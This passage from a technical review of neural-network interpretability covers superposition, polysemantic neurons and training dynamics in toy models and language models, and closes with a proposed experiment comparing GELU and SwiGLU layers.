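It is surprising that the estimate works even at 256 units, where many units attract three or more features and some features lose their first unit. A different count explains why it might. Each unit has two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight, so there are $2m$ places in all. If the $n$ features end up in different places at random, including those that had to move, the expected number of units with both places taken is

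$$m\cdot\frac{n}{2m}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2m-1}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

In a comment on the experiments, Lecomte reports that all the final weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1. Every feature therefore has a spread of one, and the mixing in an active unit is either one or two. At the start of training, each unit had Gaussian weights on all 256 features, which gives a mixing of about 85. The penalty removes nearly all of this mixing, and the rest is due to the collisions.

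Avoiding collisions by adding width takes many units. A network with 256 features needs more than 16,384 units, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number of collisions below one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds the same quadratic scaling for sparse autoencoders. It proves that with at least $n^2$ neurons, every feature very probably has a neuron that, before training begins, responds to it much more strongly than to any other feature.

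### Can a collision come undone?

Two features can share a unit without causing errors here, because no two features ever occur together in the training data. A reader of the post objected that a shared unit would cause errors if features sometimes occurred together, and predicted that there would then be far fewer polysemantic units. The authors replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, and agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

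The equations suggest that coincidences between features would have to act early in training to affect where the features are stored. Suppose two features already share a unit, with weights of 1 and −1, and training shifts a small amount $\delta$ of the second feature to an empty unit. The penalty rises in proportion to $\delta$. The error on inputs with both features falls only in proportion to $\delta^2$, because a weight of $-\delta$ in the empty unit would reduce it just as much as a weight of $\delta$. For small $\delta$, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so gradient flow returns the feature to the shared unit. This holds however often the features coincide, once the two weights have reached 1 and −1.

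Lecomte and colleagues propose separating the features of a polysemantic unit by duplicating the unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training. In their model, the noise should determine which copy each feature settles on. The two features would end up on different copies about half the time, and one could repeat the procedure on the pairs that did not separate.

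*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compares training with an L1 penalty to starting with biases that are negative on average. A network with negative initial biases and no penalty became about as monosemantic as the best network trained with the penalty, and it reached a lower loss. Because the biases changed only the starting point, networks trained with the same loss function can differ in how monosemantic they become.

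### More features than dimensions

When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of initial weights can give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what training does instead. Their autoencoder compresses $n$ features into $m<n$ hidden dimensions and reconstructs them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

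The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L=\Big\langle\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2\Big\rangle .$$

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2 .$$

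The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In a linear network the cost of overlap always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, and with a single feature present at full strength, the second sum becomes

$$\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i+b_j)^2 .$$

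Negative overlaps now add nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. If all importances are one and all biases are zero, this loss is the same as that of Lecomte and colleagues without the L1 penalty.

Overlap still causes errors when several features are present at once, so sparsity determines whether it is worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and lost the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

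### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has one hidden dimension, and one can work it out by hand. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I$, let each be present with probability $p$, and leave out the biases. A present feature has a mean square of $1/3$, so dropping the less important one costs $\min(1,I)\,p/3$. Storing the features as $+1$ and $-1$ costs nothing unless both are present. In that case each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of $1/6$, so the cost is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Sharing the dimension is therefore better than dropping a feature if

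$$p<\frac{2\min(1,I)}{1+I}.$$

| Importance of the second feature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing is better than dropping below $p=$ | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The more the two features differ in importance, the sparser they have to be before sharing the dimension is worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, with sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension and using the dimension for the second feature alone. Shi and colleagues describe another regime, in which both features are important and dense. The two directions then align, and the hidden unit stores the sum of the features. For equally important features and no biases, this is the best option when $p$ is above roughly 0.6. The network then represents what the two features have in common, and neither can be recovered accurately.

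Whether both features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. The linear readout in the first section could recover at most half the variance of each feature, because the other feature acts as noise of equal variance no matter how rarely both are active at once. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are active, so it approaches full recovery as the features become sparser.

### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden dimensions as a budget that the features share. They define the capacity of a feature as

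$$C_i=\frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j=i$. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of one. Each member of an opposite pair has $\tfrac12$, and each corner of a regular pentagon has $\tfrac25$. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as a feature's "dimensionality". With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they found that the average capacity stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsities because the features kept forming opposite pairs.

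In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature with fractional capacity; otherwise, moving capacity from one to another would help. A feature gets a whole dimension if the benefit of a little more capacity is above this common level even at full capacity, and gets nothing if that benefit is below it even at zero.

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_ix_i^2$, where the $x_i$ are independent features with mean zero and variance one, and $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network outputs $\|Wx\|^2$ plus a bias, and its average loss is

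$$(k-1)\sum_i(\|w_i\|^2-v_i)^2+2\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

Here $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. As $k$ increases, fitting each feature becomes more important relative to avoiding overlap. Features share dimensions only if $k>3$, and then only those with importances between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the common marginal level.

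Sparse features that equal $+a$ or $-a$ with total probability $p$, and are otherwise zero, have kurtosis $1/p$, so they never share a dimension if they are present more than a third of the time. At $p=0.05$, the range of importance over which features share dimensions spans a factor of 9.5. If six such features are equally important and there are three dimensions, each feature gets half a dimension. If one feature's importance changes while the others stay at 1, the formulas give it a full dimension when its importance is above about 2.2 and none when it is below about 0.16.

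Capacity depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. Rotating the hidden layer changes neither, so the optimal capacities do not determine how many units carry a feature. Scherlis and colleagues call a feature with fractional capacity polysemantic, but their theory describes how features share dimensions rather than how single units respond.

Their network also shows that quadratic units do not always localise features. Its outgoing weights are fixed at one, so while the weights are small, each unit's incoming weights grow in proportion to their size. Rotating the hidden units does not change the network's output. Gaussian initial weights should therefore lead to distributed features, by the reasoning given earlier for linear networks. In the quadratic networks of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the incoming and outgoing weights amplify each other,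 so the larger units outgrow the others.

### Which features a larger network stores

In larger networks too, the number of stored features depends on width and sparsity. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 present on average. They counted the represented features with a participation ratio over the lengths of the feature directions. The count always exceeded the number of dimensions, so superposition occurred at every width they tried.

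In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and one with directions of length close to zero. As the width increased, the first group grew until it contained every feature. Guo and colleagues derive that this requires a width proportional to $E\ln(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of features present. In their setting, this critical width is about 265 times a constant of order one. The loss decreases slowly with width below the critical width, and roughly as one over the width above it. When some features are more frequent than others, narrow networks tend to keep the frequent ones.

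The data also shape how the directions overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), an autoencoder stored twelve features whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature directions also formed a ring, following the main correlations in the data. With six or more, they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction. Elhage and colleagues had already found that networks put correlated features at right angles if there is room and side by side otherwise.

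### Jumps during training

The toy models learn in sudden steps. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacity of each feature in a network that ended with all its features in opposite pairs. The capacities of some features jumped from one value to another, the features exchanged places, and the loss dropped at the same moments. In another network, with two sets of three correlated features and three dimensions, the features first took the directions that a linear network would learn. They later spread out to form the corners of an octahedron.

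In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues explain the plateaus for six features in two dimensions, with one feature present at a time. They prove that the gradient is zero at several arrangements in which the represented features form the corners of a regular polygon and the others are at zero. The losses below follow from their formulas.

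| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square, two features missing | 0.111 |
| Pentagon, one feature missing | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, with the average value as output for the missing feature | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 |

One set of SGD runs started close to a square, and another started from a broader range of weights. The plateaus in the loss matched the polygons and their variants. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, and a measure of the solution's complexity rose as the loss fell.

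Chen, Lau and colleagues relate this staircase to the saddle-to-saddle dynamics of linear networks. The two are similar, but in the theory of Zhang and colleagues each new stage uses one more unit or direction. Here, a square already needs both hidden dimensions, so the effective width stays at two throughout the move from square to pentagon, while the number of features sharing those dimensions increases.

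Training does not always reach the best arrangement. None of their runs went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. They also calculated that a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible set of weights by how well it fits the data, would favour the hexagon after about 600 to 700 examples. The SGD runs used 1,000, so the pentagons that remained resulted from the path training took.

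### Rotation, mixing and overlap

Superposition depends mainly on how many features there are, how sparse they are and how much they matter to the loss. Which units carry them is a separate matter. In the basic autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, one can rotate the hidden layer freely, because the output depends only on $W^\top W$. Take four features stored as two opposite pairs in two hidden units:

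| Position of the two pairs | Spread of each feature | Mixing in each unit | Cosine within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the axes of the units | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 4 | −1 |

Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same loss. The rotation doubles both the spread and the mixing but leaves the superposition unchanged. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, at least one unit must carry more than one feature, so this kind of superposition implies polysemantic units. Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition, because rotating perpendicular feature directions can make every unit polysemantic, as in arrangement C.

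The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives further ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. One is a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers. It can use the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big],$$

with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. Every neuron then responds to both $x$ and $y$, although the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has four neurons. Someone who tested the neurons one input at a time would call them polysemantic. If the features were $x+y$ and $x-y$ instead, each neuron would carry only one.

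The axes of the units matter again if the hidden layer has its own activation function. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and stored ten features of decreasing importance in five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, the network kept five features, each in its own neuron. At intermediate sparsity, it had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. When features were present at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature occupied a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. If the strengths within a pair are equal, the spread is two and the mixing is four. These solutions are distributed, polysemantic and in superposition. But they trained 1,000 networks for each setting and show only the one with the lowest loss, so the results show which arrangements achieve a low loss, not which ones gradient descent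 usually finds.

A chance collision is harder to classify. The two features' directions are opposite and the decoder can read back both features, so they are in superposition by the definition used here. They also meet Elhage and colleagues' formal test, that $W^\top W$ has no inverse. Yet the network has enough dimensions for every feature, and each collision leaves one dimension unused. With 256 features and 256 units, about 64 units hold two features and another 64 hold none. Superposition is unnecessary once a network has as many dimensions as features, but avoiding collisions through width alone takes a number of units proportional to the square of the number of features.

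These cases limit Zhang and colleagues' remark, which pairs localised features with monosemantic units and distributed features with polysemantic ones. In Lecomte and colleagues' networks, every feature is localised and many units are silent, but up to a quarter of all units are polysemantic. The ReLU and modular addition networks discussed earlier have distributed features but monosemantic units. What the remark says about localised and distributed features can still hold under its assumptions, but extending it to monosemantic and polysemantic units requires further assumptions about how the features share the units.

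### Where the order of learning could matter

Learning the features one after another would not prevent chance collisions in Lecomte and colleagues' model. When a unit already represents one feature with a positive weight, a second feature is still about as likely to be learned there with a negative weight. Among the linear attention heads discussed earlier, a head with a single key-query pair can represent only one direction, so it cannot learn a second feature in this way.

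The order of learning can matter more when features compete for dimensions. This can be deduced from the loss of the basic autoencoder. If its weights start near zero, with no biases and one feature present at a time, the overlaps are negligible at first, and each feature's direction lengthens exponentially at a rate proportional to its importance times its frequency. Suppose two features are equally frequent and the second has 70 per cent of the importance of the first. From initial weights of $10^{-6}$, the second has reached a length of only about 0.016 when the first is fully grown. From then on, the first feature pushes the second away from any direction in which they overlap positively. Each feature therefore has its own timescale, and these timescales affect the angles between directions as well as the order in which the features appear.

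If all features are equally frequent and important, the data distribution cannot determine which ones a narrow network drops. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the random initial weights and the random training examples must have determined this. Width and sparsity determine how many features get a direction, but an early lead in training could decide whether a particular feature is one of them.

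Superposition can also affect timescales. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a student matrix to reproduce a teacher that rescales 1,024 features that occur at very different frequencies. Without superposition, feature $i$ approaches its target at a rate proportional to its frequency, so the network learns the features one after another. If frequency falls as $i^{-1.1}$, the hundredth feature takes about 160 times as long to learn as the first. If all features are also equally important in the teacher, the loss falls only as $t^{-0.09}$.

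They then used a fixed random matrix to compress the features into fewer dimensions, which mixed them before they reached the student. The features now improved together, and the loss fell roughly as $1/t$ during the middle of training, whatever the frequencies. Compression therefore seems to even out the timescales that the data would otherwise separate. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compression, however, because only the compressed networks had a ReLU and trainable biases, and Chen, Chen and colleagues report that the $1/t$ decline depends on these. The matrix was also fixed, so the experiment shows how superposition affects the speed of learning but not how the order of learning would affect superposition.

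## Language models: what the theory predicts and what neurons show

Most of the networks discussed so far have one hidden layer, but a language model has dozens of transformer blocks. The timescale account can make predictions about a language model only if it holds for a layer inside a deep network.

### From two layers to many

Zhang and colleagues analyse growth only in two-layer networks, but they conjecture that the same rule applies to each layer of a deeper network. Directions would separate if the layer's units are linear in their own weights, and units would separate if they are quadratic. Weights in other layers don't count towards this order, because all the units in the layer share them.

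The second hidden layer of a three-layer linear network shows why sharing matters. Let $W$ be the first layer's weights, so that unit $i$ computes $u_i\cdot(Wx)$. While all the weights are small,

$$\dot v_i=\Sigma_{yx}W^\top u_i,\qquad \dot u_i=W\,\Sigma_{yx}^\top v_i .$$

As $W$ grows, every unit grows faster, so the layer speeds up much as a quadratic one does. But each unit's equations are linear in its own weights and contain the same $W$, so two units with proportional weights stay in proportion, as they do in a two-layer network. Linear attention also multiplies three sets of weights, but each head has its own copy of all three, so a head's growth speeds up only that head. This derivation covers early growth in deep linear networks. For other deep networks, the conjecture rests on simulations.

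Zhang and colleagues trained six deep networks, including the deep ReLU and quadratic ones mentioned earlier, and plotted the first layer's weights after the first drop in the loss. The weights lay along one direction in two linear networks, one of them convolutional, and along one ray in the ReLU versions of both. A single unit had grown in the quadratic network and in a small linear transformer (an attention layer followed by two linear layers). By the end of training, the first layer's effective width had risen from one to two in all six networks.

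The conjecture predicts the right pattern each time, but only the first layer was shown. The two networks with localised features also had 10 units per layer, compared with 50 in the others, and narrow layers make localisation more likely.

Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer. Zhang and colleagues found that in four-layer linear and ReLU networks, skipped layers could stay near zero while the others learned, and that the network then trained about as fast as a shallower one. They leave open which layers of a transformer take on new units as its function becomes more complex.

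For smooth activation functions, there is now a proof about the first stage of training at any depth. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study fully connected networks with one output. The first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$, and the rest start at order one. If $\Gamma$ is the length of the correlation vector $\langle yx\rangle$, the time to leave the saddle at zero is, up to constant factors:

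| Layers that start small | Escape time | Effect of making them ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/\Gamma$ | almost none |
| 2 | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\Gamma$ | adds a fixed delay |
| 3 | $1/(\Gamma\varepsilon)$ | ten times as long |
| 4 | $1/(\Gamma\varepsilon^2)$ | a hundred times as long |

Total depth affects only the constants. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each $r$ at a single initial scale. The formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales.

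Their proof extends the conservation law for linear networks. With a nonlinear activation $\sigma$, the imbalance between neighbouring layers drifts at a rate governed by

$$z\,\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z),$$

which is zero for a linear function. For GELU at $z=0.01$ it is about $4\times10^{-5}$, less than one per cent of the unit's response. The small layers therefore stay nearly balanced until the escape, and the whole network behaves like a linear one that amplifies a single direction.

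The same proof shows that several features can grow together as the network leaves the saddle. If the target is a sum of nonlinear features, they all grow through one shared direction, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the input correlations. Suppose two equally strong features lie along perpendicular directions and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. The first layer's weights then grow along the line halfway between the two features, and each unit has a mixing of two. Since the network is nearly linear at this stage, the rotation argument for linear networks suggests a spread of about a third of the units. A deep GELU network of this kind should therefore be both distributed and polysemantic early in training. The proof covers training only up to the first escape from the saddle, so later training could still separate the features.

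### GELU units and gated units

Each transformer block contains a fully connected layer, usually called the MLP, and the "neurons" of language-model research are its hidden units. In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron has one vector of incoming weights and the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Most recent open models use gated units instead. The commonest kind, SwiGLU, has two vectors of incoming weights, a gate $g_i$ and a second vector $u_i$, and multiplies their responses:

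$$\varphi(x;g_i,u_i)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

Near zero, $\mathrm{GELU}(z)\approx z/2+0.40z^2$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\approx z/2+z^2/4$. By the lowest-order rule, a GELU unit therefore counts as linear in its own weights. A SwiGLU unit counts as quadratic because its first term is $\tfrac12(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$.

With one output and small weights, gradient flow gives the gated unit the early equations

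$$\dot v_i=\tfrac12\,g_i^\top Mu_i,\qquad \dot g_i=\tfrac12\,v_iMu_i,\qquad \dot u_i=\tfrac12\,v_iMg_i,\qquad M=\langle y\,xx^\top\rangle .$$

The matrix that governs $g_i$ and $u_i$ together has eigenvalues of both signs whenever $M$ is not zero, which satisfies the condition in Proposition 5. One gated unit should therefore grow much larger than the others, while a GELU layer should spread what it learns over many units. Linear attention has equations of the same form as the gated units, with the key and query in place of $g_i$ and $u_i$.

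The theory predicts more localised features in gated layers. This is an inference from the rule of Zhang and colleagues, who did not simulate gated units.

Skip connections and normalisation make the two-layer equations more relevant to transformers than they might seem. Skip connections carry the signal past layers that have not yet learned anything, and normalisation restores it to a standard size before it enters each MLP. The delay before an MLP with small weights starts to learn therefore depends only on how long its own weights take to grow. This time should scale as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with GELU units, as with the linear units discussed earlier, and as $1/\varepsilon$ with gated units, as with the quadratic ones.

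Ordinary training departs from the theory's assumptions, starting with the size of the initial weights. These are often drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a layer has 4,096 inputs of typical size one, then $g_i\cdot x$ has a standard deviation of 1.28. For an input of 1.28, SiLU returns 1.00, while its linear term would give 0.64. So each gate is already open for some inputs and nearly closed for others before training begins. Where it is open, the unit is close to linear in $u_i$ and $v_i$, which weakens the self-reinforcing growth.

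The optimiser also differs from the one in the theory. Language models usually train with AdamW, and Adam's nearly uniform steps can let small units keep pace with large ones. In addition, Proposition 5 covers only a single output, while a language model's MLP outputs a vector with thousands of entries.

Weight decay gives a separate reason to expect localised features in gated layers, even when the initial weights are not small. SwiGLU behaves like $\tfrac12(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$ when the gate's input is very small and like $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$ when it is large. Both expressions have degree two in the incoming weights, so by the earlier calculation, copies of a unit incur a larger weight-decay penalty than a single unit. GELU has degree one at both extremes, so copies incur no extra penalty. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so this calculation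 is only a guide for real models.

The rule predicts less about attention. A softmax head with zero key and query weights averages its inputs, so its first term has order zero. The value weights of all the heads can start growing before any head has learned where to attend.

A direct test would compare two models that differ only in their hidden units, but none of the studies described below does this. The closest is the work on SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax over the whole layer. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post summarising the results, reports that switching to SoLU raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35 to 60 per cent. The switch may also have made other features harder to find.

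SoLU shows that the activation function can change what neurons look like, but the timescale account does not explain the change. Near zero, the softmax multiplies every neuron by the same factor, so SoLU, like GELU, is linear in a unit's own weights. SoLU neurons also compete directly through the softmax, but the theory assumes units affect each other only through the layer's output.

### How many jobs a neuron has

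Research on language models has mostly measured mixing (whether one neuron responds to several features) rather than spread (how many neurons store one feature). Anthropic (2023) made an influential case that single neurons are the wrong unit of study because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

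In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A SwiGLU neuron can produce positive or negative values, and Cammarata calls each sign of its output a "pole". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

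Counting poles rather than neurons can understate mixing. A neuron that carries two unrelated features with opposite signs, as in arrangement D and the chance collisions in Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder, would count as two clean poles. Every neuron could therefore mix two features even if every pole carried only one.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small MLPs. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activity into "modes" with different roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

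The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. These tests show that the descriptions capture much of what a neuron does, though a good description may list more than one function.

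*Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even neurons that stand out for a single concept respond to several, in both encoder and decoder language models. Each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap between ranges. These findings do not necessarily contradict the Goodfire results. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence through activations in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range, so a study of strong activations could find only one function for a neuron that has several across its whole range.

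Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) grade such overlap instead of sorting neurons into two classes. Their score compares a neuron's activations across concepts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two distributions are. This score, too, describes single neurons rather than how a feature is spread across them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret these vectors in words, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

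One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has SwiGLU units, shows how this differs from counting inputs. The neuron adds the word "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate it did not mention John. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its output is the same in both cases. The 1 per cent figure therefore doesn't contradict studies that find neurons with unrelated inputs.

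Some measures of selectivity also depend on which tokens a neuron receives. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how few distinct tokens account for a neuron's strongest activations. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. But in two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

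The older, discouraging results come largely from models with ReLU or GELU neurons, and the recent, encouraging ones from gated models. This difference is not clear support for the timescale account, because the models also differ in size, training data and the tools that researchers used. Cammarata recalls that an automated study in 2023 rated only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure, and attributes the improvement since then to better tools and newer models.

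Cammarata's experiments with image models show how much architecture can matter. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were interpretable at first, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. In smaller versions of the improved network, neurons responded to broader concepts instead of unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

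### How many neurons a feature needs

A neuron that does only one thing may be one of hundreds doing the same thing. If 100 neurons all did nothing but add "John", each would count as clean, but the feature would have a spread of 100. This is arrangement B, which ReLU networks reach in the simple theory. Evidence about spread therefore has to come from counting the neurons involved in a single feature or behaviour.

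Work on circuits comes closest. A circuit is a set of components that together account for a particular behaviour of a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. They used neurons to build a method that traces circuits by attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes to an output.

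Small circuits of neurons could hardly account for a model's behaviour if features were spread evenly over a third of every layer, so the result is evidence against very wide spread in the circuits examined. A small circuit could still contain one neuron for a feature or ten, and an automatic search may leave out redundant copies because removing them has little effect.

Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Whole facts therefore appear to be distributed across interpretable neurons. The prediction that gated MLPs, such as Llama's, learn localised features could still hold, because each feature used to recall a fact could be stored in one neuron. Recalling who wrote a book, for example, may use separate features for the title, the profession and the name,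 and the model can reach the answer by several paths.

The performance of neurons as detectors is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to find harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This gap would be expected if some of the information lies outside the selected neurons, because a classifier can combine weak signals from many neurons. But the classifiers' labelled training data could explain the gap by itself.

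Other researchers have counted the neurons that a model needs for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The table shows the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, and its last row is calculated from their layer counts, 18 and 62.

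| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number needed per token | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Average number needed per layer | about 780 | about 4,600 |

In the other three families of models without experts, the number rose by a factor of 1.4 to 6. The result also depends on the method of counting. Goodfire's test did not cover a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept by Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 to 18 per cent.

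These counts do not measure spread, because many features are active on any one token. A layer that uses 4,600 neurons could have 4,600 localised features active, or 46 features each spread over 100 neurons. The rise with model size is ambiguous in the same way, since larger models may use more features per token, more neurons per feature, or both.

Gating can also make activity look sparse before a model has learned anything. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the strongest 7.8 per cent would account for 38 per cent of the total squared activity. An untrained gated unit with small weights computes roughly the product of two independent Gaussians, for which the share is 62 per cent. Part of the sparsity in a gated model may therefore come from the multiplication.

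Other methods can also give misleading results on untrained networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) review cases in which sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. For claims about where features are stored, one such alternative is that the same pattern would appear without training.

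### How neurons change during training

It is impossible to tell from the final weights alone which units grew first, because different training histories can lead to the same arrangement. A localised feature might result from one unit's early lead, from weight decay that removed its copies, or from an optimiser that favours the axes of the units. Measuring growth rates requires copies of the model saved during training.

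Cammarata has followed neurons through training and describes a pattern called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one feature and later to related ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list of the inputs that activate this neuron after training would look like an arbitrary mixture.

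The growth equations may explain this. The pull on a gated unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight $v_i$. Once a unit has learned "iy", its outgoing weight is large, so it can pick up a related input faster than a small unit can learn that input from scratch. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that attention heads with several key-query pairs behave this way. But the outgoing weight also multiplies the pull on incoming weights in GELU units, so observing recursive generalisation would not show which kind of timescale separation had occurred.

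Later training seems to build on the roles that neurons already have. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pre-training. To see neurons grow as the theory describes, researchers would therefore have to observe them early in pre-training, before their roles settle.

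### A measurement that could test the account

The experiment would train pairs of small transformers from scratch, one with GELU units and one with SwiGLU units, on the same data in the same order. A SwiGLU unit is gated and has three weight vectors instead of two, so the SwiGLU layers would need two thirds as many units to match the total number of weights. The first runs should use small initial weights and plain gradient descent without weight decay, to meet the theory's assumptions as closely as possible.

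Researchers have to choose the features independently of the neurons, because if they start from a neuron and ask what it does, they will miss other neurons that do the same thing. An artificial language with known rules would provide a list of features in advance. Researchers could then measure how much of each feature's effect on the output passes through each neuron, and compute the spread from these strengths. The count should include every layer, because Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers can contribute to the same feature.

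If a GELU layer has 1,500 units and its early growth is close to linear, a feature should have a spread of about 500 at that stage. In the gated layer of 1,000 units, the spread should be closer to one or two. Both estimates are based on Gaussian initial weights and exclude later nonlinear changes, but they differ enough for a rough measurement to distinguish them.

Plotting the size of each unit's weights along the feature's direction over time, using saved copies of the model, would show whether growth rates caused the difference. In the GELU layer, the logarithms of these sizes should rise along parallel lines, because growth proportional to size preserves ratios. In the gated layer, their reciprocals should fall along parallel lines, and the leading unit should outgrow the rest.

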